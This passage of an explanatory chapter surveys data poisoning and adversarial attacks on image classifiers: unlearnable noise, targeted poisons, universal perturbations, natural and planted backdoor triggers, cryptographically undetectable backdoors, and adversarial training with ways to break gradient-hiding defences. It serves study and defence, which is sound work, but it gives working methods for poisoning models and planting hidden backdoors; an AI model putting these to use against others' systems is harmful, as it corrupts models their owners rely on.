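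An accuracy below 10% means the network has learned something systematically wrong. If the dog images carry noise that resembles cats, the network learns to associate cat-like patterns with the label "dog", and then misclassifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by relabelling each image with the class the original network assigned to it. Networks trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as networks trained on clean ones.

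On ImageNet, untargeted noise at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 66.6% to 36.6%, while noise that pushed each class towards a different fixed class lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise pushed most images towards a small number of classes, so it predicted the labels poorly and the network did not learn to use it.

In earlier experiments, Huang and colleagues concluded that adversarial noise computed separately for each image could not prevent learning. They used 20 steps instead of 250, and later papers often give this as the reason for the disagreement. The number of steps may not fully explain it, since Fowl and colleagues report that the one-step FGSM also makes an effective poison.

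Huang and colleagues took the opposite approach and calculated *error-minimising noise*, which makes the training images easier to classify. They called the results *unlearnable examples*. Someone might add such noise to photographs before posting them online, to stop companies from training on them without permission. The calculation looks for noise and weights that lower the loss together:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

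The person protecting the images trains a surrogate model for a few steps, then adjusts the noise in every image to lower the surrogate's loss, and repeats both stages until the surrogate makes almost no errors. The adjustment uses projected gradient descent as in an adversarial attack, but subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it.

A new network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to 19.9% when each training image had its own noise, and to 16.4% when all images in a class shared one pattern. A new network starts with random weights and a high loss, so it has to learn something to reach a low loss, and the evidence suggests that it learns the noise. Huang and colleagues instead explain that a loss near zero leaves the network nothing to learn, but this describes the surrogate at the end of the noise calculation, not a new network at the start of training.

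### Noise that a linear classifier can sort

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers to predict each image's label from its noise alone, using noise from several such methods. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of the training labels. It fitted 91.5% of the labels for untargeted adversarial noise, and 100% for targeted adversarial noise, error-minimising noise and two other kinds. Noise that differs in every image can therefore still be *linearly separable*, meaning that weighted sums of pixel values are enough to tell the classes apart.

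One experiment tested whether separability was enough to cause the damage, using noise made without a network or any images. Each class was assigned a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and random points were scattered around it. Each coordinate of a point was then enlarged into a patch of eight by eight pixels, and the result was scaled down until it was faint. Making this noise for CIFAR-10 takes less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising or adversarial noise. A network trained on images with this noise had a clean accuracy of 13.5%, compared with 94.7% for one trained without it.

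The patches were essential. Without them, the noise was just as separable, but networks trained with random cropping and flipping still reached high accuracy. So, as with the checkerboard trigger, separability is not quite enough, and the pattern must also still work under ordinary training.

If a linear classifier can recognize the noise, it may also be useful for designing it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, train a linear classifier on the clean images and use it to calculate the noise. The classifier should be able to predict the label from the noise alone, and the altered image should otherwise give it no basis for favoring one class over another. The calculation took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with more than 11 hours for the method of Fowl and colleagues. Training on the altered images reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.1% to 12.8% for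 CIFAR-10 and from 66.0% to 2.3% for 100 ImageNet classes, although the noise came from a model far simpler than the networks it affected.

Liu and colleagues argue that unlearnable noise works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. Their evidence is that the networks become easier to fool with FGSM. When half the training images had the noise, an FGSM attack of size 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points, compared with 28 for a network trained only on the clean half. But vulnerability to FGSM is a doubtful measure of linearity. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist perturbations were more linear than ordinary ones, so the larger drop may show only that the network's scores change more steeply with the input.

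### Clean images, compression and pretraining

Unlearnable noise protects a dataset only if nearly every image has it. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. A network trained on all the images reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on only the clean 20%. The noisy images contributed little, but they didn't prevent the network from learning from the clean ones.

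Liu and colleagues explain this by looking at one training step. Let $\alpha$ be the share of images with noise, and let $L_u$ and $L_c$ be the average losses on the noisy and clean images. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the clean images by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \big[\alpha \nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero, and only $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$ remains. The noisy images then slow the learning from clean images without misdirecting it. Liu and colleagues assume in their proof that the gradients are at right angles, and their measurements during training support this. The difficulty doesn't arise for a backdoor, because clean images rarely contain anything that contradicts its trigger.

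Protecting a whole class is more effective. When Huang and colleagues altered every training image of a bird, the network misclassified most unaltered birds but still recognised the other classes. They also protected all the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face collection. The network recognised these 50 people in 16% of unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. It was still fairly good at judging whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other people's photographs.

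JPEG compression weakens this noise and many faint triggers. Liu and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 images at different quality settings and measured the clean accuracy of networks trained on them.

| Noise in the training images | Uncompressed | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 91.0% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 24.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
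| Adversarial (Fowl and colleagues) | 19.1% | 20.1% | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Synthetic patches (Yu and colleagues) | 23.9% | 26.2% | 34.7% | 79.3% |
| From a linear classifier (Liu and colleagues) | 12.9% | 35.3% | 50.9% | 76.7% |

At the lowest quality, the adversarial noise made almost no difference. The synthetic patches survived moderate compression best, probably because they are eight pixels wide and contain little fine detail.

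In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 earlier methods of making images unlearnable against a defence based on JPEG compression. For 11 of them, accuracy recovered to between 79% and 82%. Their own method adds a slight colour shift, the same for every image in a class, to noise of up to 8/255. Compression doesn't remove a uniform colour shift, and accuracy stayed at 28.9%. It rose to 57.5% when the defender cleaned the images with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise. The comparison with earlier methods isn't quite equal, because the colour shift comes on top of the usual noise budget.

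Most of these experiments used networks trained from random weights, but developers often start with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept the first two of such a network's four main blocks fixed and trained the rest on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 18.5% to 64.9% with error-minimising noise, and from 13.9% to 79.3% with another type of noise. Training on clean images in the same setup gave 90.5%. Fixing the last two blocks helped much less.

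Researchers have concluded that the early layers of a pretrained network act as a filter. These layers learned from natural photographs to pass on shapes and textures, and they can't adapt to the noise if their weights stay fixed. Someone who knows the exact pretrained weights can calculate noise that gets through the filter, but that noise works less well on networks with different weights.

Even low clean accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned nothing about the protected images. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works and found that small changes to a trained network's weights could recover knowledge that the noise seemed to have hidden. Adversarial training can also restore much of the accuracy. Unlearnable noise therefore makes it harder to train on a photographer's pictures but doesn't reliably prevent it.

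### Changing the answer for one test image

Noise in a few training images can also make a network misclassify one test image that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker does not alter the test image, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

In the toy classifier, suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a truck to count as a ship. Measure pixel values from mid-grey, so that they can be positive or negative, and suppose each differs from it by about 0.2. Training on an image labelled "ship" adds a small multiple of that image to the weights, including any noise in it. The attacker therefore adds 8/255 to each pixel value of the ship where the truck photograph is brighter than mid-grey and subtracts 8/255 where it is darker. Apart from the step size and the factor $c$, this noise raises the truck's score by

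$$3072 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.2 \approx 19$$

For an unrelated test image, the signs agree about half the time, and the typical effect is $\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.2 \approx 0.35$. The noise therefore affects the chosen photograph about 55 times as strongly as an unrelated one. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the noise would also affect images similar to the chosen truck.

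In a deep network, copying the target's pixels faintly isn't enough. Poison Frogs, an attack that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018, copies its internal features instead. Let $g(x)$ be the activity in one of the network's last layers, $t$ the chosen test image and $b$ an ordinary training image from the class that the attacker wants. The attacker solves

$$\min_x\ \|g(x)-g(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

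The first term gives the poisoned image features similar to the target's, and the second keeps it looking like $b$ to a person. Training on the poisoned image with its correct label moves the class boundary so that the target is likely to end up on the poisoned image's side. This works best when the victim trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, because the attacker can calculate the poison for features that won't change. Fixed layers can therefore help this attack, even though they can weaken unlearnable noise. If the victim retrains every layer, the poisoned image and the target may no longer have similar features.

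Witches' Brew does not need fixed features because it matches weight gradients, as Sleeper Agent later did for triggers. Training on the poisoned images pushes the weights in the direction that would give the chosen test image the wrong label. The attacker needs only one image to be misclassified, so poisoning a small share of the dataset can be enough.

Fowl and colleagues had earlier adapted this gradient matching to reduce accuracy on all test images. In their later comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on images poisoned this way still had a clean accuracy of 53.7%, compared with 6.25% for adversarial noise.

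### Effects on ordinary test images

The table compares what each kind of training noise does when nobody alters the test images. A backdoor trigger is included for contrast.

| Noise in the training images | Labels | Result on unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random, different in each image | Correct | Accuracy falls by a few percentage points |
| Random, the same throughout each class | Correct | Accuracy falls sharply later in training |
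| Adversarial, towards another class | Changed to that class | The network classifies many images correctly, although its training images looked mislabelled |
| Adversarial | Correct | Accuracy can fall below guessing if every training image has the noise |
| Error-minimising | Correct | Accuracy falls close to guessing if nearly every training image has the noise |
| Aimed at one test image | Correct | The chosen image gets the wrong label and most others are unaffected |
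| Backdoor trigger | Correct or wrong | Almost nothing changes until someone adds the trigger |

Some unlearnable noise can also act much like a trigger when added to test images. Liu and colleagues took noise from randomly chosen training images and added it to clean test images. A network trained on their noise gave the label that belonged to the noise 96.4% of the time, whatever the picture showed. A network trained on a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training did so only 18% of the time, even though its clean accuracy was also very low, so a simple link between noise and label can't explain every method.

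## Cases that are hard to classify as one or the other

Some patterns make a model misclassify almost any image, as a backdoor trigger would, even though nobody tampered with the model's training. Some backdoors also respond to patterns that the attacker never used.

### One perturbation for most images

The toy classifier's score is a weighted sum, so a noise pattern that lowers one ship's score by 4.8 lowers every ship's score by 4.8. Any ship that scored below 4.8 is then classified as a truck. Trucks are still classified as trucks, because the noise lowers their scores too.

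In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so it isn't obvious that one pattern could fool it on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single pattern $v$ that stays within a budget $\xi$ and changes the predicted label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of natural images:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi, \qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \geq 1-\delta$$

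One method for making a single pattern that changes the labels of many images starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and adjusts the result to stay within a size limit. It repeats this until the pattern changes the labels of enough images in the set.

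"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to make one pattern for each of six networks. Each pattern changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding the patterns to 50,000 new pictures changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. For one network, a pattern made from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of new pictures.

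A universal perturbation fooled 85% of pictures, while random noise of the same Euclidean size fooled only about 10%. To explain the gap, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many pictures and found that most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 main directions fooled nearly 38% of other pictures. The decision boundaries near different images therefore seem to have similar orientations, so one pattern can push many images across them.

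"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes a single noise pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. The method doesn't choose a target class, but most of the fooled images were given one of a few "dominant labels". A universal perturbation can therefore behave somewhat like a backdoor trigger even when it isn't designed to produce a particular label.

### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

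Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched ordinary models for triggers that produce a chosen target class. They found 315 of these triggers, which they call *natural backdoors*, in 56 downloaded models, 40 of which were image classifiers. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels produced the target label on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger.

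They also searched 20 CIFAR-10 models for counterparts of known backdoor attacks, allowing changes no larger than those in the original attack. The table shows the average success rate across models, using the best of five or six target classes for each.

| Form of the trigger | Success in unpoisoned models |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced with another class | 99.95% |
| Faint noise that depends on the image | 95.53% |
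| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Faintly blended pattern | 86.39% |
| Stripes, as in SIG | 68.65% |
| Warping, as in WaNet | 31.50% |

The top row means little, because a picture that is half airplane arguably deserves the label "airplane". The warping result is more informative. Nguyen and Tran's warp almost always succeeded on a network poisoned to recognise it, so poisoning can teach a response that ordinary training mostly doesn't produce. However, the search only approximated warping, and a better search might do somewhat better.

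Tao and colleagues then built triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset, which fits the earlier evidence that different networks learn similar non-robust features.

### "A trigger is only a universal perturbation"

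These results suggest an argument against treating backdoors as a separate kind of weakness:

1. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a model misclassify most images.
2. A trigger is also one fixed change that makes a model misclassify most images.
3. Models that nobody poisoned respond to such changes, including ones that lead to a chosen label.
4. A trigger is therefore only a universal perturbation, and poisoning is just one way to create a model that has one.

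Backdoor triggers don't always add the same pattern to every image. Sample-specific triggers add different noise to each one, and warping triggers move whatever the image contains. Tao and colleagues cover these cases by defining a trigger as a fixed *transformation*, which may change different images differently, as long as people would still give each image its original label. They deliberately leave how the model acquired the weakness out of their definition. They compare the weakness to a flaw in ordinary software, which an intruder can exploit whether a programmer put it there on purpose or by mistake.

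Even with that correction, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises describe how a finished model behaves, and two models can behave alike for different reasons. A natural patch works because of what the model learned in ordinary training, whereas the checkerboard trigger hardly affected clean networks and worked only after poisoning.

The argument does support the more modest claim that someone protecting a finished model should worry about both natural and planted patches, because the natural ones can do as much damage.

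### New triggers for someone else's backdoor

Another way to separate the two would be to say that only the attacker can use a backdoor, whereas anyone with the model can compute a universal perturbation. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tested this by trying to take over poisoned classifiers without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data. Their procedure has four steps:

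1. Place a noise-removing network in front of the poisoned classifier and take a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the combined system harder to fool with faint noise.
2. Calculate large adversarial perturbations against the combined system. They tend to contain dense patches of colour that a person can see.
3. Have a person choose a suspicious patch, then either crop it or fill a square with its main colour.
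4. Paste the square on other images and give them to the original poisoned classifier.

On a five-class ImageNet classifier, the attacker's trigger succeeded 72.6% of the time and the best new trigger 89.2%, although the two looked quite different. The new triggers succeeded more often than the attacker's on all six poisoned ImageNet classifiers, in tests of 50 or 200 images each.

For four of the six poisoned classifiers, Sun and colleagues trained only the last layer of an existing network. That layer could detect the trigger only through features the network already had, so any other pattern that activated the same features would probably work too. This may be why substitute triggers were so easy to find, but the method also succeeded on poisoned classifiers that other people had trained, from the public TrojAI collection.

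When researchers choose patches by eye, their own skill can affect the result, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. So they gave the task to five people with only basic knowledge of machine learning, whose triggers succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The method applies only to backdoors with patch triggers, so the test doesn't show that non-experts could find substitutes for triggers that warp the image or blend in another picture.

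The figure for clean classifiers is low, even though Tao and colleagues found natural patches in them, probably because the search methods differed. Tao and colleagues optimised the whole patch over many images, while the volunteers picked a colour or a crop by eye and could miss a patch that works. Poisoning seems to make such a patch much easier to find.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can reveal

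Sun and colleagues conclude that poisoned classifiers have no secret backdoors. This can't be true of every backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to construct one that outsiders can't activate. They imagine a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The company delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key, with which it can turn an image $x$ into a nearby image $x'$ that gets the opposite label:

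$$\|x'-x\| \leq \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient test $A$ gives nearly the same results for both:

$$\Big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\Big| \leq n^{-\omega(1)}$$

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of $n$.

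If the customer can only send inputs and see the answers, the theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a small circuit that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature, a code that only the key holder can produce but anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. The key holder activates the backdoor by writing the right signature into an image, for instance in the lowest bits of its pixel values.

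A customer who inspects the weights might notice the circuit, but even then, no efficient method could find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's signed images wouldn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

The other main theorem allows the customer to see all the weights and the training data, but covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks of *random Fourier features*, which have one hidden layer:

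$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest company draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ at random, then learns only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest company uses the same data and algorithm but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding the key to an image then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(z+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi z)$, every term changes sign, which reverses the classifier's answer.

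For this version, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption. For inputs with $d$ values and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the key changes about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of the values, and the change has a Euclidean size of about $d^{\varepsilon}$. They say natural adversarial perturbations need a size of about $\sqrt d$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $d^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.2 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

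The guarantee has important limits. Training never adjusts the random features, whereas it adjusts every layer of an ordinary image classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive such training. Anyone who sees one image before and after the change can also steal the key by subtracting the two and reusing the difference. Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image blocks changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who expects this can prepare a larger change.

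*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the lattice-based version of its backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. If so, the planted backdoor is real and undetectable but gives its owner no advantage over an attacker who uses ordinary adversarial noise.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deeper networks that does give the key holder an advantage. Under similar assumptions, no one else can efficiently find such strong examples, and even a test with unlimited computing time can hardly detect the tampering. But the key produces different inputs with almost identical outputs, which is the reverse of a backdoor's usual effect. The construction also needs a fixed random first layer, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too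 much. For the usual kind of backdoor, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended provable undetectability to pretrained multilayer image classifiers, measured against a reference model with random noise added to its weights.

### "A backdoor is only a feature of the data"

Someone who can't find a backdoor in the weights might look for it in the training images instead. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

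1. A network learns patterns that help predict the labels of its training images.
2. A trigger is a pattern that predicts the target label in the poisoned images.
3. Natural images contain patterns that do the same, and the dataset doesn't show which ones an attacker put there.
4. Without assumptions about natural images or about the attack, no method can therefore tell a trigger from an ordinary feature.

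In an experiment meant to support the third premise, researchers pasted hats on ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier trained on these pictures more likely to answer "cat". The researchers also point to triggers that nobody planted. A tennis ball added to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer".

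The tennis ball is a weak example because the picture does contain a tennis ball. Antlers are a better example because a horse with antlers pasted on is still a horse.

A more serious objection is that people know a good deal about photographs and labels. A checkerboard over every pixel doesn't look like part of a natural scene, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" has the wrong label. But using this knowledge means making an assumption about the data, which is consistent with the argument that a defender must make one. An attacker who expects the assumption can choose a trigger that satisfies it, such as a hat on a correctly labelled cat.

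The argument therefore holds for detection, but it doesn't show that a backdoor is *only* a feature, because a backdoor can differ in origin from other features even if nobody can tell from the dataset. If the owner removed the altered cats and retrained the model, the hat would lose the influence that the attacker gave it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that would make detection possible, namely that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which models favour the training label on images with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ of their training images have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

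$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The trigger must have greater strength, at a chosen $k$, than any other feature that appears in equally many images. The argument is that an effective trigger must take the model from a low margin without poison to a high margin with it, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

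They tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, usually training 100,000 models for each on random halves of the data. In seven versions, when they compared a random poisoned image with a random clean one, the poisoned image had the higher estimated trigger strength at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, the figure was only 60.9%. That version had 2,500 poisoned images, so a typical half contained about 1,250, and the trigger already worked so well that one more made almost no difference. Its measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99.3%.

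The failure reveals a gap in the reasoning, which shows only that the strength is large for some $k$, not that it is large for the $k$ a defender chooses. The detection method worked well with suitable subsets. In one version, removing the highest-scoring 10% of images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 percentage points.

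### Four possible criteria

The table applies four possible tests to these cases. "Tampering" here includes changes to the training images, the weights or the random numbers.

| Case | Does the pattern work without the tampering? | Does one pattern work on most images? | Does it work on other models? | Can outsiders find a working pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
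| Natural patch trigger | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Planted patch trigger | Rarely | Yes | If they learned from the same poison | Yes, often a different one |
| Signature backdoor | No | No | No | No |
| Random-feature backdoor | Not reliably | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, from one altered image |

Checking whether one pattern works on most images does not reliably distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial noise. Universal perturbations work on most images even though nobody planted them. The signature backdoor is planted, but each image needs its own signature.

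Transfer between models doesn't reliably distinguish adversarial noise from a backdoor trigger. It shows that the models share a weakness, which may come from the same training photographs or from the same attacker. A weakness left by ordinary training should appear in many models, and when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each universal perturbation on the five networks they hadn't used to make it, it changed between 39% and 74% of labels. But Nakkiran's adversarial examples didn't transfer, although they exploited networks that no one had tampered with. A backdoor can also appear in many models, since a poisoned dataset can give the same one to every model trained on it.

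Secrecy can't be used to distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial noise. Sun and colleagues found new triggers, which let outsiders exploit a backdoor without knowing the original trigger, and an attacker can keep a universal perturbation secret. Of the cases in the table, only the signature backdoor depends on a secret that outsiders can't work around.

The best way to classify a pattern is by whether it would also fool a model trained in the same way without the tampering. Universal perturbations and natural backdoors would largely still work on such a model, while planted triggers mostly would not. The substitute triggers that outsiders found hardly affected clean classifiers, so they count as part of the planted backdoor even though the attacker never used them. This seems right, because the poisoning taught the classifier to respond to a broader range of patterns than the attacker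 needed.

Distinguishing a backdoor trigger from adversarial noise requires asking whether the untampered model would be vulnerable to that particular pattern. Asking whether it would be vulnerable to any pattern at all doesn't help, because nearly every ordinary network has adversarial examples.

The cats with hats show a limit of even this criterion. Suppose the same pictures had entered the dataset because a photographer liked putting hats on cats. Training would produce the same model, in which a hat pushes the classification towards "cat", and removing the pictures would weaken that response in both cases. Only one case involves tampering, but an owner would need to know where the pictures came from to tell which.

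The criterion is also hard to apply in practice, because someone who downloads a finished model usually can't repeat its training. With Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, even a customer who trained a clean copy wouldn't know which pattern to try on it.

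## Defences against adversarial perturbations

An owner who takes every training photograph and checks every label can keep poisoned images out, but the finished classifier will still be vulnerable to faint noise. To remove that weakness, the owner has to change the training or process each image before the model classifies it. Researchers have proposed defences of both kinds for more than a decade, and others have broken most of them. The defence that has held up best is *adversarial training*, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

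### Training against the attacker

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a contest between two calculations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem. The outer part is the owner's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change, averaged over images. If the result were close to zero, no permitted perturbation could fool the model, whatever method the attacker used. In practice, projected gradient descent (PGD) stands in for the worst attacker. For CIFAR-10, the loop is:

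1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. For each image, start at a random point within 8/255 of it and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 against the current weights.
3. Calculate the weight gradient on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights as in ordinary training.
5. Repeat with the next batch, and calculate a new perturbation whenever an image comes round again.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the worst-case loss. Deep networks aren't smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

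The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained on one-step perturbations of 8/255 learned to recognise the narrow set of patterns that the one-step method produces, and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Some small networks that did well with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

The toy classifier of ships and trucks shows what the training changes. Its worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the adversarial loss is

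$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-ys+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)\Big)$$

Ordinary training enlarges any weight that helps to separate the classes. In adversarial training, a larger weight also increases the effect of the attacker's perturbation, so it helps only if the value it multiplies differs between classes by more than the attacker can change it.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

This explains why robust models lose clean accuracy. In the earlier example of ships and trucks with a coarse, robust feature and a fine, fragile one, the best linear rule for clean images uses both features and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.1 cuts the rule's accuracy to about 8%. The most robust linear rule uses only the coarse feature. It is right 82% of the time under attack, but only 84% of the time on clean images.

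Mądry and colleagues saw a smaller loss of accuracy on real photographs. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is inevitable. It is inevitable in the example because the robust information is too weak to identify every ship. Photographs may contain enough robust information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, since people classify them accurately without being fooled by most faint noise.

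Robust training also requires a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust training also needs far more data than CIFAR-10 has, so they trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images from generative models. The training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations on 32-by-32-pixel images, and the model reached 74% robust accuracy.

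More computing power would improve robustness only slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what they had used. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method.

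### Defences that hide the gradient

Another kind of defence, which takes less computation, interferes with how the attacker calculates a perturbation. It can remove the gradient that projected gradient descent (PGD) needs without making the model any harder to fool.

If the owner of the toy classifier multiplies every weight by 100, no prediction changes, because every score keeps its sign. But a ship that scored 2.4 now scores 240, and the factor $c$ in its pixel gradient falls to about $10^{-104}$. Most programs use 32-bit numbers and round this to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and a test counts the ship as safe. An attacker who divides the scores by 100 before calculating the gradient can still fool the model just as easily.

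Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many published defences worked this way, often without their designers realising it. Some included an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Rounding each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 4 gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same. The attacker can avoid this problem by including the rounding when calculating the scores but ignoring it when calculating the gradient. In the toy classifier, a change of 8 steps moves every rounded value by 8, so the attack still lowers the score by 4.8.

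More generally, if a defence passes the image through a step $g$ that changes it only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues call the general method *backward pass differentiable approximation*. Other defences transformed the image at random, so that a gradient from one random draw misled the attacker. The attacker can solve this by averaging the gradients over many draws, much as averaging over simulated blurs and angles helps a perturbation survive a camera. A third group of defences ran the image through a long chain of repeated calculations, in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attacker can avoid the chain by searching over a different set of variables.

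The defence *thermometer encoding* was a test of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000, to stop the network from behaving like a weighted sum. When a network used this encoding without adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

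"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven hid their gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks didn't lower the accuracy of the other two, adversarial training and a variant of it, below what their designers had claimed.

Four signs can reveal a hidden gradient:

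- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the picture entirely.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.

### Attacks designed for one defence

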